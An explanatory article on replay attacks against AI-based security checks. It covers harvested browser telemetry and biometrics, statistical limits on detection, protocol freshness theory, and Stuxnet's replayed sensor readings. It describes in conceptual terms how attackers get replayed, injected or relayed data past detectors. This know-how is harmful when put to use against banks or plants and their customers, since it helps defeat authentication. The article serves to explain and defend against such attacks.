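# Replay attacks on AI-based security: how stolen real data passes as authentic, and how it can be detected

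## How replay attacks work, and when real data is inauthentic

In a replay attack, an attacker captures data that a real person, device or process produced and later presents it to a security check as if it were new. The *Glossary* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the classic form, in which the attacker resends earlier messages between a legitimate user and the verifying system to pose as that user. The technique is older than machine learning, but it matters for AI-based security because many systems now use a trained model to judge whether a login, a face, a voice or a stream of sensor readings looks real, and replayed data looks real because it was recorded from a real source.

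Suppose a customer, Ana, signs in to her bank from her laptop on Monday. The login page runs a script that collects telemetry, the measurements a web page or app sends to a security service. The telemetry includes a browser fingerprint, a set of attributes that together distinguish one browser from most others, such as its version, its language, the screen size and the way the machine draws a test image. It also includes the path and timing of Ana's mouse pointer as it moves from the password box to the button. Using such movements to recognise people, or to tell people from bots, is called behavioural biometrics. Malicious code on the laptop copies all of this, along with her password. On Thursday a stranger's script opens the same login page, enters the password and sends Monday's measurements in place of its own. The bank's server receives a fingerprint from a real laptop and a pointer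 path that a human hand drew. This data is real but inauthentic, because it is presented as coming from Thursday's visitor when it was recorded from Ana on Monday.

Banks and other websites collect such data widely, often where an outside observer would miss it. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) recorded fingerprinting scripts while real people browsed 3,000 top-ranked websites. Automated crawls missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites found this way, partly because some scripts run only on login pages or only after tracking a real user's interaction.

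How useful a stolen fingerprint is to an attacker depends on how distinctive it is and how long it lasts. Andriamilanto, Allard and colleagues (2020) measured both in *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication*, using about 4.1 million fingerprints of 216 attributes each. The fingerprints came from nearly 2 million browsers that visited two French web pages between December 2016 and June 2017. About 81% of the fingerprints belonged to a single browser, though the share was only 42% among mobile browsers. On average, 91% of a browser's attributes stayed the same between two visits, even when the visits were nearly six months apart. Browsers have changed since 2017, so the exact shares may be different now, but figures like these suggest that a fingerprint changes very little in three days.

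An attacker who guessed a fingerprint would rarely succeed. Attribute values picked at random contradict one another, such as a phone's browser name beside a desktop's screen size. Picking common fingerprints works little better. Andriamilanto and colleagues cite a test on 30,000 of their fingerprints in which an attacker who knew the exact distribution and could try the four most common fingerprints impersonated 0.21% of users. A recorded fingerprint avoids contradictions because all its values come from one real machine.

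### From measurements to a verdict

A machine-learning defence turns such data into a decision in four steps. First, a script, camera, microphone or other sensor captures the raw measurements. Software then reduces these to features, which are numbers such as the pointer's average speed or how often it changes direction. A model trained on past examples combines the features into a score, say from 0 (certainly a bot) to 1 (certainly human). Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold its operator has chosen and lets in every session that reaches it. Face recognition works similarly. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes systems in which a neural network extracts features from the photograph and a simpler classifier compares them with the user's stored samples, known as the template.

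Suppose 1,000 sessions arrive, of which 900 are authentic and 100 are attacks. At a threshold of 0.7, the system flags 9 authentic sessions and lets in 20 attacks. Its false positive rate, the share of authentic sessions wrongly flagged, is 9 out of 900, or 1%. Its false negative rate, the share of attacks wrongly accepted, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9, the system might let in only 5 attacks but flag 45 authentic sessions, making both rates 5%. When the two rates are equal, their shared value is called the equal error rate, which researchers often quote as a single measure of accuracy.

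All such rates depend on what the testers counted as an attack. Andriamilanto and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.61% for a simple rule that compares a fingerprint with the one on file. In that test, an error means that the rule confused one browser with another. If a stranger's computer sent a copy of Ana's fingerprint, it would count as a correct match. Scoring models have the same weakness, because identical measurements give identical features and an identical score. A model that accepted a session on Monday will accept a copy of it on Thursday, unless the system checks something besides the recorded values.

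### Genuine data and authentic data

Data is genuine if a human, device or process produced it and nobody fabricated any of it. It is also authentic if the party presenting it produced it for this occasion and in this context. On Monday, Ana's telemetry was both. On Thursday it was still genuine but no longer authentic, because it had become harvested data. Harvested data is genuine data that someone has captured from its source, usually without consent, for another party to use later, and criminals trade in it.

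*AI Data Poisoning*, an undated post by Kasada, a company that sells defences against bots, describes replayed data as "technically real" but "inauthentic because it wasn't originally generated by the person using it". This is a good description, but it covers only who produced the data.

Archivists work with a fuller version. Kastenhofer (2015), in *The logic of archival authenticity*, quotes the definition in ISO 15489, the international standard on records management: an authentic record is provably what it purports to be, and it comes from the person and the time that it purports to come from. Whether its content is true is a separate matter, which archivists call reliability. A letter full of lies can be an authentic letter. InterPARES's *What is an authentic record in the traditional environment?*, a template from a research project on the preservation of records, draws the same line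 between trusting a record's content and believing its provenance. (It uses "genuineness" for the quality of being what a record purports to be, which is close to what authenticity means for a login, so the words need some care in moving from one field to the other.)

For security purposes, data is authentic when it has the right source, time and context, and nobody has altered it. Each of these four conditions can fail while the other three hold.

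In paid puzzle-solving, only the source of the data is inauthentic. Many websites use a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to keep out bots, and Kasada's *Adversarial Techniques* describes services that solve these puzzles for attackers at about 50 cents per thousand. When a service employs people to solve them, the answer is fresh, matches the puzzle the website set, and arrives unaltered, but it comes from a worker rather than the visitor who submits it.

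When people replay their own data, only the time is false. For example, a delivery driver whose employer's app asks for a new selfie at the start of each shift might submit yesterday's from the same phone. The selfie is unedited and shows the right person, but it isn't evidence of who is driving today. Backdating a paper record is similar. Kastenhofer recalls professors at the University of Vienna who recorded oral exams with the correct examiner but a false date, chosen so that the university's computer system would accept it as falling within the semester.

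NIST's example of cross-site request forgery shows a failure of context. A customer has her bank open in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email, which makes her browser send the bank an order for a large transfer. The order arrives unaltered from the right browser during a live session, but she never meant to give it. Systems that let people use one login for many websites face a related problem, because a statement that a user has logged in could be passed from the site it was meant for to another. They address this with audience restriction, which ties each statement to a named recipient.

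Alteration alone would occur if Ana ordered a payment from her own laptop, on the bank's own page, and malware changed the account number before the order was sent. Kastenhofer describes a similar archival case. Thomas Lowry, an amateur historian, used a fountain pen to change the date on a pardon by Abraham Lincoln from 1864 to 1865, which made it look like Lincoln's last official act. The US National Archives put the pardon on display, and an archivist noticed only in 2011 that the 5 was darker than the other digits. This case is not purely alteration, because the new digit also gave the pardon a false time.

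Thursday's login meets the condition on alteration but fails those on source and time. A digital signature, the standard tool for showing that data is intact, does not establish the data's date. NIST notes that signatures protect authenticity and integrity but offer no protection against replay. It also defines authenticity more narrowly than the four conditions do, requiring only that data originated from its purported source, so a signed message that an attacker sends a second time still meets the definition. NIST therefore lists replay resistance separately, and a login process typically gains it by requiring an output that is valid for only one authentication.

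Replayed data lacks freshness, the property of having been produced for the current session. To check for freshness, a system commonly sends a nonce, a value it uses only once, and requires an answer that incorporates it. NIST uses the term for a value that never repeats with the same key, whether or not it is unpredictable. A nonce used as a challenge should also be unpredictable, because an attacker who can predict the next value may be able to collect the answer in advance.

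### Replay and poisoning

Kasada's post uses "AI data poisoning" as its title and as a chart label for traffic that, by the company's account, consisted of harvested data replayed at a streaming service. The label is misleading because NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, reserves "poisoning" for the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies training samples, or tampers with the model itself, and the model learns the wrong thing. A replay attack doesn't change the model. The attacker sends the harvested data to a model already in use and gets a verdict that would have been right for the original session.

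Kasada's post first uses the term for training-stage attacks, in which someone sneaks in data that teaches a model to ignore real threats, and then stretches it to cover replays. Kasada's page on adversarial techniques stretches it further to include fake but statistically plausible data. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a bank adds a freshness check to catch replays, it still hasn't repaired a model that learned from corrupt examples, and cleaning the training data does nothing to stop a script that replays real data.

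Replays become poisoning if a system learns from the sessions it accepts. Suppose the bank retrains its model every month on recent traffic and labels each accepted session "human". If it accepts 5,000 sessions in which a bot replays Ana's pointer path, the next training set will contain 5,000 copies of that path labelled "human". The new model may then rate similar pointer paths as more normal than the old one did.

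Stored profiles have a similar weakness. In the login scheme that Andriamilanto and colleagues outline, a new fingerprint that matches one of the user's registered browsers replaces the stored one, provided the password and any other factors also match. This keeps the record current as the browser changes. An exact replay of a stolen fingerprint would therefore restore the record to what it was at the time of the theft. A copy with a few changed attributes, if it still matched, would replace the stored fingerprint with the altered version.

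Lovisotto and colleagues tested drift of this kind in face recognition, where some systems add accepted images to the user's template. Their attacker presents a series of crafted samples, each a little closer to the attacker's own face, until the system accepts the attacker as well as the owner. This worked in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew the recognition network, and in around 15% when the attacker did not. They also propose a countermeasure that looks for successive updates pointing in one direction. It caught over 99% of attacks after two samples, but its equal error rate was between 7% and 14%, which is fairly high if every genuine change of beard or lighting has to pass the check. The attacker crafted the samples and did not replay recordings, so the experiment shows that accepted input can corrupt a template, but not how often replays do so in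 practice. Some products require more evidence before they update a template. Windows Hello, for example, required a PIN or password when the study appeared.

### Replay beside its neighbours

Security writing often runs replay together with several other attacks on the same systems. The table sets out the pure forms.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Is the data genuine? | What is false |
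|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of an earlier session, face, voice or signal | Yes | Who is presenting it, and when it arose |
| Relay | A fresh answer from the real person or device, passed along live | Yes | Who is at the other end of the connection |
| Adversarial example | An input with changes chosen to flip the model's output | In part | The altered content |
| Synthetic media | A face, voice or movement that software generated | No | The event itself, which never took place |
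| Poisoning | Corrupt examples or parameters at the training stage | Sometimes | What the model has learned |

A relay attack passes live messages between two parties, so checking that the data is fresh does not stop it. To steal a keyless car, one thief stands by the car and another near the owner's house, and their radios carry the car's challenge to the key and the key's answer back. On the web, Andriamilanto and colleagues describe an attacker who sits between a victim on a fake login page and the real site, and passes the site's fingerprinting script to the victim's browser. An earlier study they cite accepts that this defeats a challenge in theory but argues that it takes considerable resources to carry out. The attacker needs the victim's browser during a relay, but can replay a stolen recording later.

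Unlike a replay, an adversarial example requires the attacker to change the input. In NIST's taxonomy, attackers evade a deployed model by modifying its inputs so that they stay similar to the originals but produce a different prediction. The stranger doesn't need to modify Ana's telemetry, because on Monday it already produced the prediction the stranger wants.

Real attacks are not always pure replay. The scripts in Kasada's account randomise recorded mouse movements, presumably so that no two sessions are identical, and each change makes the data a little less genuine. It is also not always possible to tell afterwards whether an attack used replay or forgery. In another post, Kasada describes bots at a North American company that posed as Chrome browsers on Windows, "likely" by forging their telemetry or by replaying an earlier legitimate challenge. The company had caught the traffic but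 did not determine which method the bots had used. Figures for "fake data" from such sources may therefore include a good deal of data that was not replayed.

### In front of the sensor and behind it

A recording can enter a system at two points. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays it to the real sensor, for instance by playing a video of Ana's face on a phone held up to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds the data in after the sensor, so the software receives the video file as if the camera had captured it. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization, defines an injection attack as replacing the sample from the capture device with another before the system extracts features.

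The difference matters for detection because a presented recording is captured a second time. The camera films a screen or a print, which adds noise and distortion that a detector can find. Lovisotto and colleagues assume an attacker who must go through the camera, and note that someone with digital access to the sensor could control the input perfectly and would not need their more laborious method. Liveness detection, a check that a biometric sample comes from a living person present at capture, can look for the marks left by a screen or print. An injected file may have none of these marks, and a good recording of a living person will contain all the signs of life the person showed at the time. Defending the path behind the sensor needs other evidence, such as attestation, a signed statement by hardware or an operating system about which device or software produced the data.

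Standards bodies treat the two kinds of attack separately. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers presentation attacks, which target the sensor, but not injection attacks. *Biometric data injection attack detection* addresses those and excludes presentation attack testing. Passing one kind of test therefore shows little about a product's resistance to the other kind of attack. An international standard for injection is still being developed, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* (2026), a trade-press report on the European Association for Biometrics. In the report, experts from the association say that presentation attacks tend to be manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat it in volume. This expert judgement is plausible, since injection doesn't require someone to hold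 up a phone each time. The article's forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028 is weaker evidence, because it comes from a market report that Biometric Update co-produced and counts replays together with device emulators and the manipulation of software interfaces.

Replays of web telemetry, such as the data Ana's bank collects, are nearly always injections. The script that measures fingerprints and pointer movements runs in the visitor's browser, on a machine the visitor controls, and Andriamilanto and colleagues assume that an attacker can set every attribute it reports. The bank has no sensor of its own on that machine and sees only the values that arrive over the network.

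## What theory says a detector can learn from the data alone

A detector that receives only the measurements from one session can tell replays from authentic sessions only if their measurements differ, at least on average. If they don't, no amount of training will help. The assumptions in the proof show where a defender has to look for other evidence.

### The false-positive limit

Let P be the probability distribution of the measurements in authentic sessions, and Q the distribution of the measurements in replays. A detector flags or accepts each session based only on its measurements. Its false positive rate is the probability that it flags an authentic session, and its detection rate is the probability that it flags a replay. Suppose an attacker harvests sessions at random from the bank's customers and replays each one exactly. Then P and Q are the same distribution, so any detector's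 detection rate equals its false positive rate.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector therefore flags only 1% of replays. In the earlier example of 900 authentic sessions and 100 attacks, if all the attacks are exact replays, the detector flags on average 9 authentic sessions and 1 attack. One flagged session in ten is an attack, the same share as in the traffic as a whole, so the bank learns nothing from a flag. Flagging more sessions doesn't help, because a detector that catches 20% of the replays also flags 20% of the authentic sessions. More training data and larger models don't help either, because the argument holds for every possible rule.

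If replayed sessions differ only slightly in distribution from authentic ones, a detector can do only slightly better than guessing. *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics* (2024), a set of lecture notes, shows that any rule's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the notes' example, one source produces numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and another produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2. A rule that flags everything above 1 never flags the first source and misses half of the second, so its error rates add up to 1/2. No rule can have a lower total, because d is also 1/2.

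The detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most d. If playback distorts a recording enough to make d equal to 0.3, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 31% of replays.

An attacker can also do better by keeping only recordings of accepted sessions, rather than harvesting at random. Malicious code on Ana's laptop can observe whether the bank let her in. If the detector always gives the same verdict on the same measurements, it will accept every replay of these sessions while still flagging 1% of honest customers. Replacing the detector helps very little. A new model with a 1% false positive rate can flag at most 1% of all authentic sessions. Since the old model accepted 99% of them, the new one flags at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%, of the sessions in the attacker's collection.

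Information theorists reached a similar result by asking what a message must contain for its receiver to have reason to trust it. *Strengthening Simmon's bound on impersonation* (1991) builds on Simmons's bound, under which an impersonator's chance of success is at least 2^(−I), where I is the information, in bits, that an authentic message carries about the secret rule the honest parties use to encode it. If the message carries none, I is 0 and the chance is 1. In *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, Maurer (2000) derived bounds of this kind by treating the receiver's decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses, much like the choice between P and Q. Raising I has a drawback, because a message that carries more information about the secret key leaves less of the key unknown to anyone who intercepts it, as Lai et al. (2009) point out in *Authentication Over Noisy Channels*.

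A copy of Ana's pointer path works so well because the path contains no information about any secret or about anything the bank chose on Thursday.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The limit holds if the detector judges each sample alone, recording and playback leave the data unchanged, the data fits the circumstances of the replay as well as it fit the original ones, and the system doesn't check the data for a response to a question it asked during the session. A defender can try to break any of these assumptions.

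The bank could keep past samples and compare each new one with them. A pointer path timed to the millisecond almost never repeats by chance, so an exact repeat is strong evidence of copying, even if each copy looks normal on its own. This works only for data that normally varies. Ana's browser sends nearly the same fingerprint at every visit, so the bank should expect repeats. An attacker can also change a few points in a path, so the bank would have to look for near matches and accept more false alarms.

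Remembering past submissions does not help, however, the first time an attacker uses a recording that the defender has never received. The attacker might record Ana on a shop's website or on a fake copy of the bank's page, or malware might capture Monday's submission and block it before it leaves her laptop. The bank then has nothing to compare the replay with, so the false-positive limit again applies in full to that sample. An attacker with 5,000 such recordings can do this 5,000 times, using each recording once. Companies can detect some of these replays by pooling their records, but only if the recordings were made on a participating site.

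Storing one-time values (nonces) instead of samples has the same weakness if the party being verified chooses them. *Injective Synchronisation* (Cremers, Mauw and de Vink, 2006) describes a protocol in which the verifier keeps every nonce it has accepted and refuses repeats. Because the party proving its identity picks the nonce, an intruder can collect a complete set of valid answers in advance and present them once. The verifier accepts them even if the honest party was switched off before the session began.

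Recording and playback may also leave traces, such as the pixel grid of a filmed screen, which move Q away from P and raise d above 0, though d may stay at 0 with an injected file. The detector can use these traces only if they survive in the features it uses. If the software shrinks the picture until the pixel grid disappears, the model can't recover it.

A detector can use context to detect a replay even when the sample itself is perfect. Suppose half of a bank's customers live in Paris and half in Montreal. Each browser reports its time zone, and the detector estimates the customer's location from the network address. The two don't match in 2% of authentic sessions, because people travel. If an attacker replays recordings of random customers through random addresses in the two cities, they won't match half the time. Each time zone and each location is as common among the replays as among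 authentic sessions, so neither signal is suspicious alone. Flagging mismatches between them catches 50% of the replays at a false positive rate of 2%. The attacker can avoid this check by sending each recording through an address in the right city.

A challenge is context that the defender chooses at random after the session has begun. It is much harder to match because a recording made earlier cannot depend on it. The bank might ask for a spoken number or a turn of the head, or send a nonce for a device to sign. In an industrial plant, the operator can add a small random signal to a machine's commands and look for it in the sensor readings. The arithmetic behind Simmons' bound also applies here. If authentic answers always pass, an earlier recording passes with an average probability of at least 2^(−I), where I is now the information that an authentic answer carries about the challenge.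 An answer that identifies one of 1,024 equally likely challenges carries 10 bits, so a random recording passes on average at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the answer would look the same whatever the challenge, I is zero and the challenge gives no protection.

### Freshness in protocol theory

Network designers worked out most of the theory of freshness decades ago. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, wanted two computers to agree on a secret key with help from a trusted server that already shared a separate key with each. They assumed an intruder could copy, alter and replay anything on the network.

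In their protocol, A sends the server both computers' names and a nonce. The server creates a conversation key and returns it with B's name and the nonce, all encrypted with A's key. The reply also contains a packet for B, encrypted with B's key, that holds the conversation key and A's name. A checks the nonce to confirm that the reply answers this request and not an earlier one, then forwards the packet to B. B encrypts a new nonce with the conversation key and sends it to A. A shows that it holds the key by returning B's nonce minus one, encrypted with the same key.

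Needham and Schroeder saw that B was in a weaker position than A, which had just asked for the key. B received a packet with nothing to show its age, so it would have to remember old keys "indefinitely" to recognise a repeat. Needham and Schroeder added B's challenge for this reason, but it did not solve the problem.

*Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) showed how an intruder can impersonate A by replaying an old packet to B, and *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (Clark, 1996) sets out the attack step by step. The intruder records the packet for B during a real session and later discovers that session's conversation key, perhaps by breaking the encryption. The intruder then sends B the old packet. B finds a well-formed key and A's name inside, and issues a new challenge encrypted with the old key. The intruder knows that key and can answer correctly. *Authentication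 Revisited* (Schroeder, Gifford and Needham) summarises the criticism that the intruder could go on pretending to be A indefinitely.

B's fresh challenge and the fresh answer to it showed that the other party held the key at that moment, but not that the key was new. The same mistake is possible with telemetry. If a bank's script signs a nonce and attaches the signature to whatever pointer data it finds in the browser, the signature may be seconds old and the data three days old. The data itself has to depend on the challenge, or a trustworthy source has to confirm when it was produced.

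Denning and Sacco's remedy was to put a timestamp in the packet. According to Clark, Needham and Schroeder preferred an extra exchange at the beginning. *A key distribution protocol using event markers* also counters the attack without requiring the computers to keep absolute time. Timestamps are attractive because they typically save one message compared with challenge and response, as Mitchell (2005) notes in *Timestamps and authentication protocols*. But they require clocks that roughly agree and a window of tolerance during which a copied message still looks new. The Security Protocols Open Repository's entry on the repaired protocol, *Denning-Sacco shared key*, describes an attack in which the intruder sends the last message again, and B takes it for a second session and accepts it.

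Needham and Schroeder had already described a remedy for this in their design for electronic mail, where sender and receiver may never be online at the same time. The receiver keeps a register of the source and timestamp of each message, and rejects a message if it is already on the register or older than a limit T. If T is ten minutes, the receiver rejects a copy that arrives after three minutes because the message is already on the register, and one that arrives after twelve because it is too old. The receiver can delete entries older than T, so the register stays small.

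A timestamp shows only when somebody stamped a message, which may be long after its contents were created. Clark illustrates this with the Wide-Mouthed Frog protocol, a textbook design in which a server forwards a key from one party to another and replaces the sender's timestamp with its own. An intruder can record the server's output and send it back as a new request, and each time the server puts a new timestamp on the same old key. Counters work without clocks. The verifier increases a number at every session and rejects any answer that contains an old one, but anybody can work out the next value.

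*A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) sorts attacks into nine combinations of where the message came from and where it went. An intruder may take the message from an earlier run of the protocol, from another run in progress at the same time, or from the current run. The message may then go back to its sender, to a third party, or to its intended recipient after a delay. Syverson calls a replay from an earlier run a classic replay. Denning and Sacco's attack is one, and so is Thursday's login with Ana's data. By this analysis, a mechanism that checks only for freshness helps only against classic replays.

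Clark gives an example of an attack that such a mechanism misses. Computer A wants to know whether B is running, so it sends B an encrypted random number and expects the number plus one in return. An intruder intercepts the challenge and sends it back to A, as if B were starting its own test. A sends back the answer, which the intruder then returns to A as B's reply. Every message is only seconds old, but B took no part in the exchange and may no longer exist.

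*A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) gives protocol designers a set of definitions to test against. The most important for replay is injective agreement. As Cremers and colleagues restate it, whenever one side completes a run, the other side must have been running the protocol with it, the two must agree on all the data, and each run on the first side must correspond to a different run on the second. They illustrate the last requirement with a car key that always sends the same encrypted unlock signal. Only the key can create the signal, so a valid signal shows that the key sent it at some point. But a thief who records the signal can open the car as often as he likes, so many unlockings can correspond to one press of the button. The bank's login fails the same requirement when it accepts two logins and Ana made only one.

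Injective agreement ensures that the verifier accepts each run only once, but not that the run is recent. If malware blocks Ana's submission on Monday and the attacker delivers it on Thursday, injective agreement still holds, because Ana has made one login and the bank has accepted one. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, therefore define recent injective agreement, which also requires the other party to have acted after the verifier began the run. They prove that unique and unpredictable nonces are enough to add this property to a protocol that already has injective agreement. The verifier creates a nonce that has never appeared before, so any answer that contains it must have come later. Their example is a medical device that reports on the state of its own software. Without recency, an attacker could store a genuine report,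 tamper with the device and then submit the stored report when the hospital asks for one.

### How large a challenge must be

A challenge protects against replay only if the attacker is unlikely to hold a recorded answer to it. If there are N equally likely challenges and the attacker has recorded answers to m of them, one attempt succeeds with probability m/N.

For instance, a bank might ask customers to read out a random four-digit number, which gives N = 10,000. An attacker who has recorded Ana reading 100 different numbers succeeds in 1% of attempts. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker gets in at least once about 63% of the time. If the bank allows only five attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to about 4.9%.

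The bank should count the challenges it issues as well as the wrong answers it receives. An attacker can abandon every session until a recorded number comes up, and respond only then. The bank would see unfinished logins followed by a correct answer, but no wrong answers.

The formula also assumes that each recording answers only one challenge. Spoken numbers fit this assumption poorly, because an attacker who can splice audio needs only ten recordings, one for each digit, to assemble all 10,000 numbers. The splices may leave traces, but the defence then depends on detecting them rather than on the size of N. Tolerance has a similar effect. If a face check asks for one of 36 head positions but accepts the neighbouring position on either side, each recording fits three challenges, and the chance of success can be as high as 3m/N. When some challenges are more common than others, the attacker's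 chance is the combined probability of the challenges they have recorded. If the 100 recorded numbers account for 20% of the bank's requests, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time.

These difficulties almost disappear with a random 128-bit nonce, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If an attacker had a billion recorded answers and made a billion attempts every second for a year, the chance of any match would be about one in 11 trillion. A device can easily sign such a number, but a person can't express it in a head movement, and reading it aloud could take 39 digits. Challenges that test for a living body therefore usually have few possible values, and those with very many show that a device, or the software on it, has just responded.

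The unpredictability of a challenge matters as much as the number of possible challenges. In a pre-play attack, the attacker predicts a challenge and collects the answer in advance. Cremers and colleagues show this for a verifier that uses a counter as its nonce, where the honest party signs the next number and completes its part before the verifier's session starts. They cite S/KEY, a one-time password login scheme, as a practical system with this weakness. Wilson and colleagues likewise note that a counter can ensure that the verifier never accepts one answer twice but cannot show that the answer is recent. For an attacker who knows the counter's next value, N is 1 regardless of how many values the counter can take.

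### What freshness cannot prove

A relay attack produces fresh data because the honest party answers the current challenge. Cremers and colleagues describe such an attack, due to Lowe, on a public-key version of Needham and Schroeder's protocol. Computer A starts a session with E, whose secret key the intruder knows. The intruder decrypts A's first message, encrypts it again for B and sends it on. B replies with a nonce that only A can read, and the intruder passes the reply to A. A treats the reply as E's, decrypts the nonce and returns it to E, which gives the intruder the number that B is waiting for. B now accepts the intruder as A. All the nonces were new and random, but B's reply did not contain B's name, so A could not tell that it came from the wrong computer. Syverson notes that tying the names of both sender and receiver to a message prevents this sort of diversion, though it does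 not prevent a straight replay to the intended recipient.

Names do not help detect the car theft described earlier, because the key is answering its own car. Each message arrives as the other side sent it, in the right order and during the current run, so the exchange satisfies even injective synchronisation, the strictest property that Cremers and colleagues define. The car wrongly concludes that the key is nearby, but no message contains the distance between them. The car would have to measure the distance another way, such as by timing the reply very precisely.

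*BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a puppet attack as one in which the attacker places the victim's own finger on a phone without consent, for instance while the victim is asleep or unconscious. Liveness detection fails, as the paper notes, because the finger is alive and belongs to the right person. The finger is also at the right distance from the phone, and the reading is new. The reading therefore meets three of the four conditions for authentic data, those on source, time and alteration. It fails only on context, because the owner never meant to unlock the phone.

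Their own system checks how the finger touches the screen. It combines the touchscreen's reading of the finger's shape with data from the phone's motion sensors, and learns how the two normally go together for one user. In tests with 38 participants, it accepted fewer than 0.90% of attacks, whether the attacker moved the victim's own finger (a puppet attack), used a fake finger or imitated the victim's touch. The result is promising, though the study was small. It is consistent with the statistical limit, because a finger moved by somebody else produces different measurements from one moved by its owner. If an attacker forced a victim who was awake to press the screen in the usual way, that difference could shrink or disappear, and a fresh challenge would not restore it.

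## Proofs from control systems about replayed sensor readings

The operator of an industrial plant can roughly predict the next sensor reading because it depends on commands from the plant's own controller. If the controller opens a heating valve, the temperature in the tank should rise by a known amount in a known time. A bank can't predict Ana's pointer this way. Control engineers have used models of how a plant responds to commands to prove when an alarm will miss a replay, and to calculate the trade-offs involved in catching one.

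### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010 after sabotaging uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical analysis of the code, describes how it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The code sat inside the plant's controller, between the sensors and the legitimate program, so both that program and the control-room screens received the recording.

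*Stuxnet 0.5*, a report by the security company Symantec on an early version of Stuxnet, describes code that closed the valves feeding uranium hexafluoride gas into the centrifuges. The code replayed normal operating values to the operators and stopped them from changing the valves. In an earlier post, Langner (2011) says Symantec had by then verified his finding, published in November 2010, that this code fed the controller pre-recorded input. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) links the 21-second recording to a different Stuxnet attack, which spun the centrifuges too fast, but Langner and Symantec both place the recording in the valve code.

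The replayed readings were genuine, and only their time was false.

### When the alarm stops noticing

Mo and Sinopoli asked in 2009 when a standard alarm would catch an attack like this. (Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares it to intruders replaying old security video during a break-in.) Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the work that followed, restate the model. The plant obeys two linear equations:

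x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

Here x is the plant's true state at step k, u the commands, y the sensor readings, and w and v random noise. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, predicts the next reading from the model and the last command. When the reading arrives, the filter corrects its estimate by the prediction error times a gain K. The controller multiplies the estimate by L to get the next command.

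The alarm squares each prediction error, scales it by the error's normal variance, adds up the results over a window of recent readings, and sounds if the sum exceeds a threshold. During normal operation the sum follows a known distribution (chi-squared), so operators can set the threshold to give any false positive rate they choose. The attacker can read and replace every sensor reading and send harmful commands, but must have recorded a long enough stretch of normal operation.

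The alarm's ability to detect a replay depends on the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC), where I is the identity matrix. If this matrix is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any vector towards zero, the alarm rate during a replay converges to the false alarm rate. The false-positive limit from the previous section then applies, even though the attacker's recording did not match the plant's current state at first.

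A tank with a single temperature shows why. Suppose its temperature stays constant unless the controller heats or cools it, and measure everything as a distance from the target temperature. Each command cancels half of the estimated deviation. The filter's estimate gives a weight of 0.6 to the new reading and 0.4 to its own prediction. The next prediction is half of that estimate:

next prediction = 0.2 × old prediction + 0.3 × reading

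During a replay, the filter receives the same readings as it did when the attacker recorded them, so the second term is the same both times and only the old prediction differs. If the prediction at the start of the replay is 10 degrees away from its value at the start of the recording, the gap shrinks to 2 degrees after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.08 after three. After that, the prediction errors are almost exactly those of the recorded period, which were normal, even if the real tank is boiling.

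In the general form given by Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021) in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, the mismatch after i steps is the initial mismatch multiplied by the i-th power of the matrix. If the matrix is unstable, the mismatch grows and the alarm catches any replay that lasts long enough. The matrix can be unstable when several quantities interact, but not in a plant with only one quantity and an optimal filter and controller, because the factor is then always smaller than 1. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* that if a designer made the matrix unstable on purpose, an attacker could destabilise the plant merely by replaying old readings.

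Other detectors would also struggle to catch a replay, not just the squared-error alarm. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) measures how well the best detector could tell an attack from normal running, and finds that this measure converges to zero during a replay. These analyses treat the recording as the output of a separate, identical plant, so they don't rule out searching the plant's own log for exact repeats. A defender who had kept that log would find many repeats if the attacker replayed a 21-second loop.

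### A secret signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands, a technique now known as physical watermarking. The controller draws new values at each step, keeps them secret and accounts for them in its predictions. It might heat the tank slightly more than necessary at one step and slightly less at the next. Replayed thermometer readings show the effect of the values drawn when they were recorded, instead of the current changes that a live thermometer would show.

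The prediction error therefore grows both because the recording lacks the response to the current signal and because it contains the response to an old one. Unlike the initial mismatch, this error doesn't die away, since the controller keeps drawing new values for the signal. Each new value serves as a challenge, and the tank's warming or cooling is the response.

The random changes also push the plant away from its target. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, describe the method as improving detection "by conceding control performance". Engineers measure the loss by combining squared deviations from the target with the squared size of the commands. Liu and colleagues show that both this measure and the extra squared prediction error during a replay rise in proportion to the signal's variance.

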